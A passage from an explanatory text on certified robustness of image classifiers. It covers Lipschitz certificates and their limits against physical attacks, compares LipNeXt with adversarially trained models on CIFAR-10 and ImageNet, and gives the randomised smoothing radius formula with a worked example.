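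Cullen and colleagues accept that the label can't change if the attacker stays within the certified budget. The practical disagreement is about whether real attackers do, and here the critics are right. Rotating an image slightly can be a large change in the 2-norm, and the paint and patches used in physical attacks change many pixels by far more than current certificates allow. A certificate is therefore weak evidence about what someone can do at the roadside, even though it is strong evidence of robustness to small digital changes.

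Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They answer that false confidence could outweigh the benefit, but present no study of how users react to certificates. Stating the norm, radius and certified accuracy together would reduce the risk of misunderstanding.

### Certified and tested defences compared

Adversarial training can target any attack that engineers can compute, including changes to lighting, but it gives no guarantee against other attacks. A Lipschitz certificate covers every change within its radius but none outside it.

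On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy is now within one percentage point of that of the best adversarially trained model described earlier. But that model still classifies about three-quarters of images correctly when AutoAttack is allowed far larger perturbations than LipNeXt's certificates cover, so LipNeXt's higher certified accuracy doesn't make it the more robust model. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy is about 23 percentage points below that of the best adversarially trained model described earlier.

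Randomised smoothing is a certified defence that works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the two most common labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The program can only estimate these probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

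Smoothing uses only inputs and outputs, so it could in principle certify a whole pipeline that ends in a choice between fixed labels, even if some stages have no derivative or finite Lipschitz constant. The obstacle is computing time, since with 1,000 noisy copies per image, a camera that takes 20 images a second would require 20,000 pipeline runs per second.
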